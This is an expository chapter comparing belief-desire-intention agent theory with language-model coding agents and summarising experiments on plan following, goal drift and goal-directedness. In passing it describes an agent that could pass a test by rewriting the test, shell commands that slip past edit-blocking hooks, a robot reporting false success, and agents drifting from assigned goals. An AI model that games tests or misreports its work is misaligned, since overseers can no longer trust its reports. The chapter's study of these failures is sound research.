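For a large job, the user can switch to a mode in which the model reads the code and proposes a plan without editing any source files. Some sessions also have a to-do list, whose items the model marks as pending, in progress or completed. The model can hand part of the work to a sub-agent, which has its own context window and returns a summary. A sub-agent usually starts without the main conversation, so its only information about the user's goal is what its instructions include.

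### Repairing a failing test

Suppose that a shop charges nothing for delivery on orders of £50 or more. A test, which is a short program that checks another program, tries an order of exactly £50 and finds a delivery charge of £4.99. The programmer asks the agent to fix the failing test. Anthropic gives a typical sequence for such a request: run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Each step has a natural description in the terms of a BDI interpreter:

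| What happens | Description in BDI terms |
|---|---|
| The request arrives | An event posts the goal that the tests pass |
| The agent runs the tests | It has adopted an intention to repair the fault and takes the first action |
| The output shows a charge of £4.99 | The agent gains the belief that the free-delivery test fails |
| The agent searches for the delivery code | The subgoal of finding the cause goes on top of the stack |
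| The file contains the condition `total > 50` | The agent gains a belief about the cause, and the subgoal leaves the stack |
| The agent changes the condition to `total >= 50` | It carries out the next action of its plan |
| The tests run again and pass | The agent believes that the goal holds |
| The agent reports the repair and stops | It drops the goal and the intention |

If the edit had broken a different test, the agent would still have the goal and would look for another way to reach it, even if no programmer had written a plan for that fault. It therefore comes closer to passing the new-means test than the can-collecting program did with its fixed library of plans.

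The same run can also be described without a stack. In training, the network acquired tendencies to continue certain texts in certain ways. When the text contains a request to fix a test but no test results, the network is likely to write a command to run the tests. After an error message, it is likely to search for the code. When the condition `total > 50` appears next to a test for an order of exactly £50, it is likely to make the edit, and after an edit with no later test run, it is likely to run the tests again. Every action changes the text, and the changed text prompts the next action, much as Herbert's stationary wheels triggered its arm to search.

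Unlike Herbert, the agent has a request, which stays in the text throughout. If the programmer had asked only why the test was failing, the agent would have come across the same error and the same line of code, but it should have explained the fault and left the file alone. Since the weights and files are the same in both cases, any systematic difference in what the agent does must come from the words of the request. If the agent's behaviour does follow those words, the request meets the conditions for an explicit goal. The second description leaves out a separate record of what the agent has settled on, but it still includes a represented goal.

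The outcome the words refer to is less certain, because the agent could also make the test pass by changing it to expect a charge of £4.99. In the can-collecting program, the plan `done` tied the label binned(can7) to a specific belief about the can. In the coding agent, the network's response to the word "fix" determines whether the agent repairs the delivery code or changes the test, unless someone states the condition more exactly.

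### The argument that this is an old design

Several researchers prefer the BDI description. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) maps beliefs to the agent's memory and its record of the world, desires to goals and constraints, and intentions to active plans and tool calls. In the coding agent, beliefs would include the test output, desires would include the request and the rules in CLAUDE.md, and intentions would include the planned edit.

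Claude Code also has something like a plan library. A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of job, and Claude Code loads only a short description of it until the job comes up. This description has much the same purpose as a BDI plan's invocation condition. But a BDI interpreter matches the condition against an event by a fixed rule, whereas the model reads the description and may or may not load the skill.

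Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, complains that the fashionable word "agentic" renames what researchers have studied since the 1990s, and that developers of the new systems risk repeating that work. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, agree about the word but identify a real change. Programmers gave the older agents explicit beliefs, goals and plans, whereas much of a language-model agent's knowledge is implicit in the network's weights, where it is hard to inspect.

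The change is clearest for beliefs. Older knowledge-based systems had an operation called Tell, which added a fact to a permanent store. Bădică and colleagues use the example of telling a language model that Google has a new chief executive. The model can use the statement while it is in the context, but its weights do not change, so the next user gets no benefit. New information also may not remove the old. When the can-collecting robot found an empty desk, its program deleted the belief about the can. But if a colleague edits the delivery code while the agent is working, the old version stays in the conversation, and the scaffold adds a note that the file has changed. The network has to give the note more weight than the outdated copy.

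Nowaczyk's mapping is partly a recommendation that the language model propose beliefs and draft plans, while the surrounding architecture adopts, monitors and revises them by explicit rules. In one of his examples, an agent looks after the batteries of a vehicle fleet. When a battery overheats, the model suggests a cause and a remedy. Other components check the remedy against policy and test it in a simulation, and a supervisor then authorises a reversible reduction in power or passes the case to a person.

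*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes Anthropic's definition of agents as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". On that definition, the model decides how to proceed, a job that Nowaczyk gives to the architecture. Systems built to either specification can contain text that someone would label a belief, a desire or an intention, but they differ in whether a program holds the agent to its intention.

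### What keeps the agent to its plan

A BDI interpreter enforces commitment. Once `fetch` was on the can-collecting robot's stack, the interpreter carried out the plan's next step even when that meant grasping at an empty desk. A to-do list doesn't bind a language model in this way, so the model can write a final answer and end the loop while "run all the tests" is still on the list. The model creates the items, marks them as completed and deletes those it no longer needs, and the program only records these changes.

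Anthropic has come to rely less on these lists. In earlier instructions for developers, it said the agent automatically created a list for any complex task with three or more steps. Anthropic now provides the list by default only to Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. It says newer models "track multi-step work without a written todo list", and advises developers to turn the list on only if their own software logs or displays it. With the newer models, the list is therefore mainly for people who want to watch the agent's progress, though it may have guided the older models.

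Standing instructions are also only text. Anthropic calls the contents of CLAUDE.md "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that the model may pick arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions. To enforce a rule, a programmer can use a hook, a command that the scaffold runs at a fixed point in the loop. For instance, a hook can block any edit to the test files and send the model the reason. But as Anthropic points out, the model can also change files by running shell commands, so a hook that checks only the editing tools will miss those changes.

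The scaffold can enforce persistence as well as prohibitions. Anthropic's `/goal` command lets the user set a condition such as "all tests in test/auth pass". Whenever the main model finishes a turn, the scaffold sends the condition and the conversation to a second, smaller model, which classifies the condition as met, not yet met, or impossible to meet. If it is not yet met, the scaffold starts another turn and gives the main model the smaller model's reason as guidance. Otherwise, the scaffold clears the goal.

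These are nearly the conditions for giving up a persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's theory. The user can also clear or replace the goal at any time, and the scaffold drops it after certain errors, such as an exhausted credit balance. The scaffold also addresses the gap that Singh found in the formal theory, where an agent has a goal but does nothing about it. If the main model replies several times in a row without using a tool, the scaffold stops the loop, leaves the goal in place and returns control to the user. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a similar feature in a rival coding agent, with a stated outcome, a way to check it and constraints the agent must not break.

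The second model runs no commands and opens no files. It judges the condition only by what has appeared in the conversation. If the main model ran one group of tests and reported that everything passed, the second model might accept the claim. A user can guard against this by naming the evidence in the condition, for example that a certain test command must finish without an error. She can also replace the second model with a script that runs the tests itself whenever the main model tries to stop. The following table compares the options for the delivery repair:

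| What the user sets up | What determines that the work is finished |
|---|---|
| A request | The model that is doing the work |
| A request and a to-do list | The same model, which also ticks off the items |
| A condition set with `/goal` | A second model that reads the conversation |
| A hook that runs the tests | The result of the test program |

Only the decision in the last row resembles the success tests in 3T, where a monitor had to report a fact before the sequencer would end a package. The simulated household robot that Shaji and colleagues tested belongs in the first row, and it sometimes reported success after it had failed. In every row, the network still chooses the steps. The scaffold can keep the agent from stopping, but it does not make the agent follow any particular plan.

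### Language models inside BDI programs

A designer who wants firmer commitment can instead start with a BDI program that calls a language model for particular tasks. Agiollo and Omicini (2025) survey such combinations in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*. They divide the BDI cycle into updating beliefs, generating options, filtering the options into intentions, and acting on the resulting plans, and examine where each system uses a learned model. They support a proposal by Ricci and colleagues for a "generative BDI" architecture, which uses generative models in managing beliefs, goals and intentions.

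A language model could have helped the can-collecting robot when a shut door stopped it on the way to the bin. The interpreter selected `gone`, and the robot began to search for a can already in its gripper. The interpreter could instead have sent the model the goal, the robot's beliefs and a list of the available actions, and requested a plan. The model might have returned a plan to knock and wait, or to take another corridor. The interpreter could then have checked that the plan used only actions the robot has, put it on the stack and carried it out. The goal binned(can7) would have stayed in the program's records, along with the program's rule for dropping it.

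Such a robot would no longer depend on a programmer to foresee every obstacle. But the check on the plan covers only its form, and a well-formed plan may still be foolish. The language model's errors can also give the program false beliefs. If the program relies on a model to decide from a camera image whether the can is in the bin, it will drop the goal whenever the model wrongly reports that the can is there. Claude Code's `/goal` has the same weakness, since the scaffold enforces whatever verdict the second model returns.

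Agiollo and Omicini take up a complaint from Ricci and colleagues about "eliminativism", the tendency to treat notions such as belief and intention as unnecessary once a learned model performs well. They concede that leaving these notions out may make some form of intelligent behaviour easier to achieve, perhaps with no ill effects in simple systems with few agents. But they object on software engineering grounds that larger systems become harder to design without such abstractions. Rao and Georgeff had defended explicit records on similar grounds. Neither argument shows that an agent needs a BDI program to repair a test.

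The survey also includes systems whose builders never mention BDI, if the systems' parts can be mapped onto it. One group of these systems stores its description of the world as text, which the survey treats as beliefs. The number of systems that fit BDI is therefore poor evidence that their builders found it useful.

### Looking again instead of remembering

The coding agent also resembles Brooks's robots in some of its habits. It runs the tests to find out whether its edit works, rather than predicting the result from a model of the program. At the start of a session it has no map of the code beyond what the instructions and saved notes contain, so it searches the folder and opens the files that seem relevant. If it needs to know what has changed, it can check the version-control system. The folder is always up to date, as the office was for Herbert, and looking at it again takes little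 effort.

Brooks required a robot to have a body, and he would have classed a coding agent with the airline reservation system. Oren Etzioni had disputed this requirement by 1993. His *Intelligence without Robots* accepted for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but denied that this requires robots. He argued that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that experiments in them cost less and avoid problems of perception and movement that he considered peripheral. His group at the University of Washington was building a "softbot", or software robot, for the UNIX operating system. The work led them to study how to plan with incomplete information and how to mix planning with action.

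A coding agent that works through a terminal is the kind of system Etzioni had in mind. It does not fully control its environment, because tests can fail even when it claims its code works, and other people can change the files while it works. But software is an unusually easy environment. A file's name stays attached to the file, whereas much of Shakey's difficulty lay in keeping the symbol BOX2 attached to the right box. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo a bad change, though not an action on a remote system. Success in a folder of code therefore supports Etzioni's claim that such environments are worth studying. It is weak evidence about Brooks's claim that perceiving and moving are the hard part, because the agent has to do little of either.

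Claude Code is still centralised in that a single model reads the context, chooses the next step and gives sub-agents their work. *A Concurrent Modular Agent* (Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that goes further in Brooks's direction. The agent has no central control loop. It consists of modules that run at the same time, many of which contain a language model. Each module has its own small task and can sense or act on the world, store and retrieve text in a shared database, and send messages to other modules. A message can start or stop the module that receives it, an arrangement inspired by the subsumption architecture. If one module fails, the others keep running.

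One of their machines, Plantbot, is a potted plant on a tracked base, with a camera, a microphone and a probe in the soil. Masumori, Maruyama and colleagues (2025) showed an earlier version at two exhibitions in Japan and describe it in *Plantbot*. In that version, one module turned the probe's readings into sentences. In one logged sequence, it generated a sentence saying that the soil was dry. A chat module then generated a message saying that the plant was thirsty and requesting water. The action module had just selected staying put because a conversation was going on, but it now selected moving in order to absorb more moisture.

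Masumori and colleagues describe this as purposeful action that emerges from distributed decisions. The log shows a chain of modules turning a sensor reading into a movement, but moving across the exhibition floor does not get the plant watered. To count as purposive, the behaviour would have to bring water to the soil reliably and adjust when something prevented it. Their analysis covers the words the modules produced and how often the robot moved or stopped, and the robot was mostly stopped. This version was also not fully distributed, since nearly everything passed through the chat module. Maruyama and colleagues later replaced that hub with the shared database.

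Their second machine, the humanoid robot ALTER3, has about 20 modules and ran for 14 hours among visitors to the 2025 architecture biennale in Venice. Maruyama and colleagues hope that intention will emerge from the exchanges between modules. Yet one module, called Desire, receives a camera image and an instruction to describe what it would want to do in that scene, and its answer serves as a guideline for action. Another module rewrites its neighbours' instructions. These texts are at least candidates for explicit goals, because other parts can read and change them. ALTER3 is therefore more like Toto, which combined distributed control with a stored destination, than like Herbert. Its shared database makes it even less like Brooks's robots, which had no common store.

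The comparison with behavior-based robots has a more basic limit inside the language model. Brooks's group built a robot one layer at a time and could watch the behavior each layer produced before adding the next. The layers of a neural network are successive stages of a single calculation, and training adjusts them together. An engineer cannot remove the upper layers and expect what remains to be a simpler agent that still runs the tests. She also cannot tell from the design what each part is for, whereas in the robot Allen she could identify the wire that carried the heading.

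Herbert's published design gives good reason to think that the robot had no internal state representing a can in the bin. Inspecting a language model's design cannot similarly rule out such states. Between reading the test output and making the edit, the network computes a very large number of intermediate values, some of which may represent the repaired program or the remaining steps. When a newer model completes a long job without a to-do list, it may be using such states or simply responding well to each new piece of text, and the conversation would look the same either way. To find out, a researcher would have to change a state inside the network, leave the context unchanged, and see whether the agent set out to repair something else.

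## Experiments on whether written goals steer language-model agents

Rewriting an agent's instructions is much easier than altering a state inside its network, so most experiments on language-model agents change the instructions. If the agent's behavior changes to match, the text works as an explicit goal, at least for that task. The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

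### Removing, cutting and reordering a plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software. Its standard instructions contain a four-step plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and test the change. The main experiment used 497 real bug reports and four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Some runs had the standard plan, and others had no plan, a plan with a step missing or added, a reordered plan, or a reminder of the plan every five steps.

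The researchers assigned each action to a step and measured how closely the run matched the plan. Their score for order was the largest number of steps whose first occurrences followed the planned order, divided by the number of steps in the plan. If the plan was to find the code, reproduce the bug, change the code and test it, an agent that swapped the first two steps would score three quarters.

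Even without a written plan, the agents followed much of the standard plan. Devstral-small usually took all four steps in order. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug, and the two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from finding the code to changing it. So when Devstral-small followed the written plan, it may have been taking steps it would have taken anyway. All four models repaired fewer bugs without the plan, but the drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, whose usual steps already resembled the plan.

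The reordered plan put changing the code before writing a test to reproduce the bug. Devstral-small often wrote the test first anyway. DeepSeek-V3 often followed the new order, but it already worked in a similar order without a plan. It repaired 196 bugs instead of 191, but the gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues counted only the bugs with consistent results across repeated runs.

The clearest sign that the text steered the agents came from the plan with no reproduction step. With this plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced the bug less consistently than with no plan, and both repaired noticeably fewer bugs. But the reminders raised the success rate of all four models.

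Some of these results are hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 did very badly with several of the altered plans, but often because it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format. The models may also have seen some of the bugs during training. The plan lists steps rather than an outcome, and the request to repair the bug stayed in the context throughout, so the experiment did not test whether a different goal would have changed what the agents did.

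A plan might also lose its influence as a run goes on. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B write a plan for household tasks in a text-based simulation. They then replayed each run with the plan deleted and the actions unchanged, and compared the model's internal states with and without the plan just before each action. On a scale where 0 means the two states point in the same direction, the average difference was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. With Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over the run instead.

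Despite the fall, the plan could still have been influencing Llama through the text about its first action. By the second action, both versions of the text contained that first action, which the plan had helped to choose, and the reasoning behind it.

In a separate test, Mehta and Datta deleted older messages during each run. The agent succeeded in 56.7 per cent of runs with its full history, 22.0 per cent with only its instructions and the four latest messages, and 20.7 per cent when it kept its plan as well. A BDI agent that lost its beliefs but kept its intentions would have similar trouble, because it would still have its next step but no record of where anything was. The surviving records give only overall totals, so the margin of error is unknown.

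Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, edited an agent's reasoning instead of its plan. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key in a small grid, pass through a locked door and reach a goal square. At each step it saw the whole grid, wrote out its reasoning and chose a direction. The researchers took part of the reasoning from one decision, put it after the prompt for another, and made the agent choose immediately. The agent gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the direction that went with the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the direction it had originally chosen for that prompt.

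A single sentence could have a similar effect. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence claiming that the agent's second choice was correct. The agent always switched to that choice when the probability of its eventual choice had been below 0.7, and it still switched in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability had been at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

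However, the agent's preference usually settled about halfway through the reasoning. Where the text identifiably stated the choice, the preference had typically settled 523 tokens (words or parts of words) before that statement. The accumulated reasoning therefore influences the action, but the sentence stating the decision may come too late to affect it. These edits also concerned the agent's next move, not the outcome it was working towards.

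All three studies resemble the editing test, and the agents pass it only in part. The text influences what the agents do, which supports the designers of BDI agents, who wanted a record that people could read and change. But some habits persist when there is no plan, or when they conflict with it. These habits are closer to Brooks's view, because they produce an orderly sequence that no record in the context prescribes.

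### Drifting from an assigned goal

A stronger editing test would change the outcome itself. One such experiment comes from research on goal drift, the tendency of an agent to depart from its assigned goal during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, set the goal as either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The stocks fell into two groups, each of which served only one of these goals.

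During the run, the agent received news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal but no orders to change. If it put 80 per cent of its budget into stocks that served its goal without this pressure and 60 per cent with it, its drift score was 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents assigned to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those assigned to cut emissions. Telling the agent to pursue only its own goal and ignore the other reduced drift in every model.

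In another version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund met a stated condition and then return to cutting emissions. Agents drifted more when the profit phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases across 240 runs. The agents were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at choosing new ones.

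Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the first phase. When they replaced it with an equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the prompt was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of such responses. The researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that an agent tends to continue the pattern of its past behaviour, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

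In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with five newer models and a more explicit prompt, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Many of the models continued in the wrong direction or only partly returned to the assigned goal.

The same researchers ran the stronger editing test. They had an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal and left the rest of the conversation in place. The table combines the results of both experiments.

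| Model | Returns to the assigned goal after taking over a drifting run | Adopts the new goal after the prompt changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without extended reasoning | Not reliably | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | Not reliably | Usually |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning | Not reliably | No |
| Qwen3-235B | Not reliably | No |

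For the last two, a history of seeking profit outweighed the goal in the prompt. Anyone could read and edit that goal, but editing it did not redirect the agent.

Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini reliably recovered from the drifting run only when it was told explicitly that its budget included the stocks it already held. Drift also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency department, where the agents had to put insured patients first, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure.

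In another test, Menon and colleagues followed the system prompt with a user message that gave the opposite goal. The two GPT models always obeyed the system prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning usually obeyed the user. Written goals steered all of these agents, but the designer could not assume which goal an agent would follow. The can-collecting robot's program avoids this problem by keeping its goals in a separate record.

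Staying on course under pressure resembles passing the obstacle test, and dropping a temporary goal at the right time resembles passing the stopping test. GPT-5.1 did well enough on these two tests and the editing test to support the case for explicit goals. The models that continued a predecessor's drift behaved more like Herbert, which chose each action based on the situation its last action had produced. Persistence is not always an advantage, as Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents showed in a fast-changing Tileworld, and an agent that ignores a rewritten goal keeps pursuing one it should have dropped.

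### Using an ability for a given goal

An agent may keep the right goal and still make little effort to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the agent's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the best average result the agent could get with its abilities. A score of 1 means the agent uses those abilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than acting at random. An agent with poor abilities can therefore score 1 on a task it performs badly.

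In one task, the agent must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the agent can measure each one any number of times, with a typical error of 10 per cent per measurement. Averaging four measurements halves this error. Two random blocks make a tower 15 centimetres high on average, so an agent that could reach 17 centimetres by measuring as well as it can, but reaches only 16, scores 0.5.

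To estimate R*, the researchers had each model find the height of a single block in a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. In other tasks, the agent had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build the towers despite random disturbances.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most fell short of a full score on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once.

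Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash in the prompt to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with the encouragement, it performed well below what its measuring ability should have allowed.

The score depends on the assumption that a small task shows an agent's full ability. A model might also have learned in training to keep its answers short, and that habit would compete with the goal in the prompt. The researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the simulation's replies, so the results are weak evidence about later agents, many of which are reasoning models.

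A more recent study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), also tries to separate a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness, by first giving the agent standard capability tests. The agent coped well with changes to its surroundings that did not make the task harder, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

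The discouraging prompt is a rough version of the devaluation test. Adams and Dickinson's rats had learned from experience that the pellets made them ill, whereas Gemini only read that its answer was worthless. Another experiment, in which a tower collapses and the agent can rebuild it or give up, is an obstacle test. Together, the experiments give only modest support to the case for explicit goals. A stated goal affects what these agents do, but it doesn't ensure that they use even the methods they have just described.

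### Steady aims and scattered errors

When an agent fails, it may be heading consistently for the wrong outcome or ending up somewhere different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by giving a model the same task many times, usually at least 30. They divided its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

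Suppose that a software repair has to pass two tests. One agent always passes the first and fails the second. Another passes exactly one of them each time, at random. Both have an error of 0.5. The first agent's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second agent passes each test half the time, so its squared bias is 0.25, its variance is 0.25 and its incoherence is 0.5.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and other tasks. Errors were more incoherent on tasks that needed more reasoning or more actions. Such tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were again more incoherent, although they succeeded about as often as the shorter ones.

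Within the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became more consistent as the models grew. Errors on the hardest questions tended to become less consistent, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

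The researchers predict that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will usually fail inconsistently rather than in pursuit of a stable goal. But an agent can have a goal and still make inconsistent errors, just as a darts player with an unsteady hand still has a target. A consistent error does not show that the agent has a different goal, because it might misread the same instruction every time. The method also requires a known correct result, so it cannot detect a goal that nobody has specified.

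The measure also depends on how often an agent fails. If an agent fails a single test at random with probability p, its error is p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence is 1 − p. Random failures therefore count as more incoherent when they are rare. This is unlikely to explain the finding about longer tasks, because the models generally failed more often on those, but it makes models with different error rates harder to compare.

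These experiments come closest to the obstacle test. Chance variation in the model's output makes each attempt slightly different, and purposive behaviour should correct for it. The results lend some support to Brooks's warning that an observer may see one purpose where the mechanism has none. They also give engineers a reason to keep a goal outside the network and have a program check whether the agent has reached it. Averaging several answers reduced the variation, but an agent that acts in the world often cannot undo an attempt and try again.

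### A target that no text states

An explicit goal does not have to be written down. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied how language models complete rhyming couplets. In three families of models, a simple classifier could read information about the coming rhyme from the network's state at the line break after the first line, before the model had written the rhyming word.

To find out whether the models used this information, the researchers altered their internal states. In Gemma-3-27B, the state at the line break helped determine the rhyme. In every other model they tested, the rhyme could be read from that state, but the state had almost no effect on it. Those models relied on the last word of the first line instead.

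Gemma's state at the line break meets the conditions for an explicit goal. It represents an outcome not yet in the text, other parts of the network set and use it, and it helps bring the outcome about. A target can also shape the words that lead up to it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), altering internal features related to rhyme changed those words more than random variation did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in much smaller ones. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that the small open models it tested chose the rhyme only when they reached it.

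This experiment applies the editing test inside the network. It supports the view that a system can direct its behaviour by representing an outcome, and also fits Brooks's objection to symbols, because the representation is a pattern of numbers rather than a formula like Shakey's. However, a rhyme is only a few words away, and similar edits are harder to make in an agent. In the grid-world experiment, Okcu and colleagues tried to steer the agent in a chosen direction by altering its internal state. This worked in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as for a random alteration of the same size.
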